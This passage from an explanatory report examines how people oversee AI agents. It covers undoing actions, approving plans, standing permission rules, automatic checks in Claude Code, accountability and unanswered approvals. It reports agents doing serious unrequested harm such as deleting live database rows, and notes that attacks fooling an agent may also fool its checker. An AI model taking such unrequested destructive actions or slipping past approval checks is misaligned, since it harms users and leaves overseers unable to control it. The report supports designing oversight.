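- the agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to restore that state
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it

An email to 2,000 customers fails the last condition once it is sent. Restoring a saved copy of a file can also do damage. In their tests, it erased paragraphs that somebody else had added in the meantime. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to sort out.

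It is also easy to misjudge what an agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was more cautious for 67. A company should test an undo by restoring something with it. Ready-made rollback tools are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works. *POLAR* (2026) goes further than most by working out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect them first.

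People can also approve a whole plan at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is impossible for people to approve each action in a long chain and recommends decisions at set points, matched to risk and reversibility. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single prompts, which suggests that plans get more attention. A vague step such as "Remove unused resources" would cover the database without mentioning it, so an approval should extend only to the actions and targets that the plan names. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the exact tool and settings when the agent asks for approval, and runs only those once approved. One approval at the start may not be enough for a long job. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

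### Rules written in advance

People could also settle questions of permission before they come up. One group in Yan's simulated day of agent actions did this, with standing rules set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Their results compare with those of the other two groups as follows:

| | Approval of every action | Model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of 7 unwanted actions | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
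| Completed, of 11 required actions | 94.1% | 96.9% | about 98% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The completion figure for the rules group comes from the 16 people whom Yan assigned at random. Another 19 joined later, when all new recruits went into that group. Among the randomly assigned participants, the rules did even worse at blocking unwanted actions, 25 percentage points below approving everything and 19 below the model's review. The rules group's time includes writing the rules, and the time saved compared with approving everything was too small to rule out chance.

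Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group, only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. People approved the other 133 when their own "ask" rules sent the decision back to them. Reading private data was never part of the task, so "never" would have blocked both attempts without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. A rule set to "ask" only postpones the question. Yan suggests that software could turn repeated answers into narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient.

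The model that first reviewed the actions had sorted them well, passing ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. If the software had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every unwanted action, but also three of the eleven required ones. There were only 18 scripted actions, so this is weak evidence of how such a model would do in general.

### Automated checks in real use

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in which Anthropic's automatic check approved them. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in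 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones.

The gap's direction agrees with the trial in which testers approved most planted commands, but its size is uncertain. The automatic check was still optional, so users who turned it on may have had safer projects or better habits. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automatic check 2.6 times as often as the others, serious harm would be equally common in both kinds of session overall.

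### Who answers for a mistake?

If an automated check replaces a human approver and the agent deletes a database, no person decided to delete it. A company can ask a person why they approved an action and discipline them for it, but it can't do either with a classifier. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 production agent systems, add that only people know what they intended, and that an attack that fools an agent may also fool the model checking it. They also point out that all 21 systems kept people involved as of April 2026. That point is weaker now, because one of those systems was Claude Code, and Anthropic made automatic checking its default for most individual and team plans that August. Users can still write rules and interrupt the agent.

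A reflexive approval provides little accountability. Wang and colleagues themselves say that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". When a user approves a disastrous action, the company can blame that user, but the click did almost nothing to prevent the damage. It may even shield from blame the people who had more influence over the outcome, such as whoever gave the agent access to live data. A company could instead hold somebody responsible for choosing the check, setting its limits and reading its logs. In a survey about permissions by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of developers wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done.

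This reply works well for routine prompts but is weaker for decisions that somebody may want to contest, such as rejecting a job applicant. The person who set the threshold never looked at that applicant and can explain only the threshold. For the few decisions like this, a named person should examine the case, with enough time to do it properly.

### When nobody answers

How an agent should treat silence depends on which trigger made it ask. It can take its default if nobody says which room they want, but it should treat silence as a refusal when it asks whether it may delete the database. *Research-Native by Construction* never lets the system approve a high-risk confirmation automatically, whatever level of autonomy the user has set. The system also rejects ambiguous replies, since asking again does far less harm than misreading an answer about something irreversible.

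A system that asks humans questions also needs a rule for requests that go unanswered. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for large teams of agents, keeps a question open after it times out and passes it to the superior of the agent responsible. Meanwhile, the agent that asked can do other work that doesn't assume the answer will be yes.

An approval that arrives late may no longer be safe to act on. Suppose the agent asks on Friday to delete the database, a colleague starts using it over the weekend, and the manager approves the deletion on Monday. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that controls what agents may execute, checks an approved action again under current conditions before allowing it to run. This would catch the problem if those conditions include who is using the database.

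The payroll has no harmless default, so the company needs a backup. In the earlier example, a 2% chance that the manager couldn't answer before payday raised the expected cost of asking to $205. If a second approver is equally reliable and the two are unavailable independently, the chance that neither answers is 0.04%, and the cost falls to about $9. The agent then needs about 98% confidence to pay without asking, instead of 59%. The company should also decide beforehand whether the agent may repeat last month's payments if both approvers are away for the same holiday.
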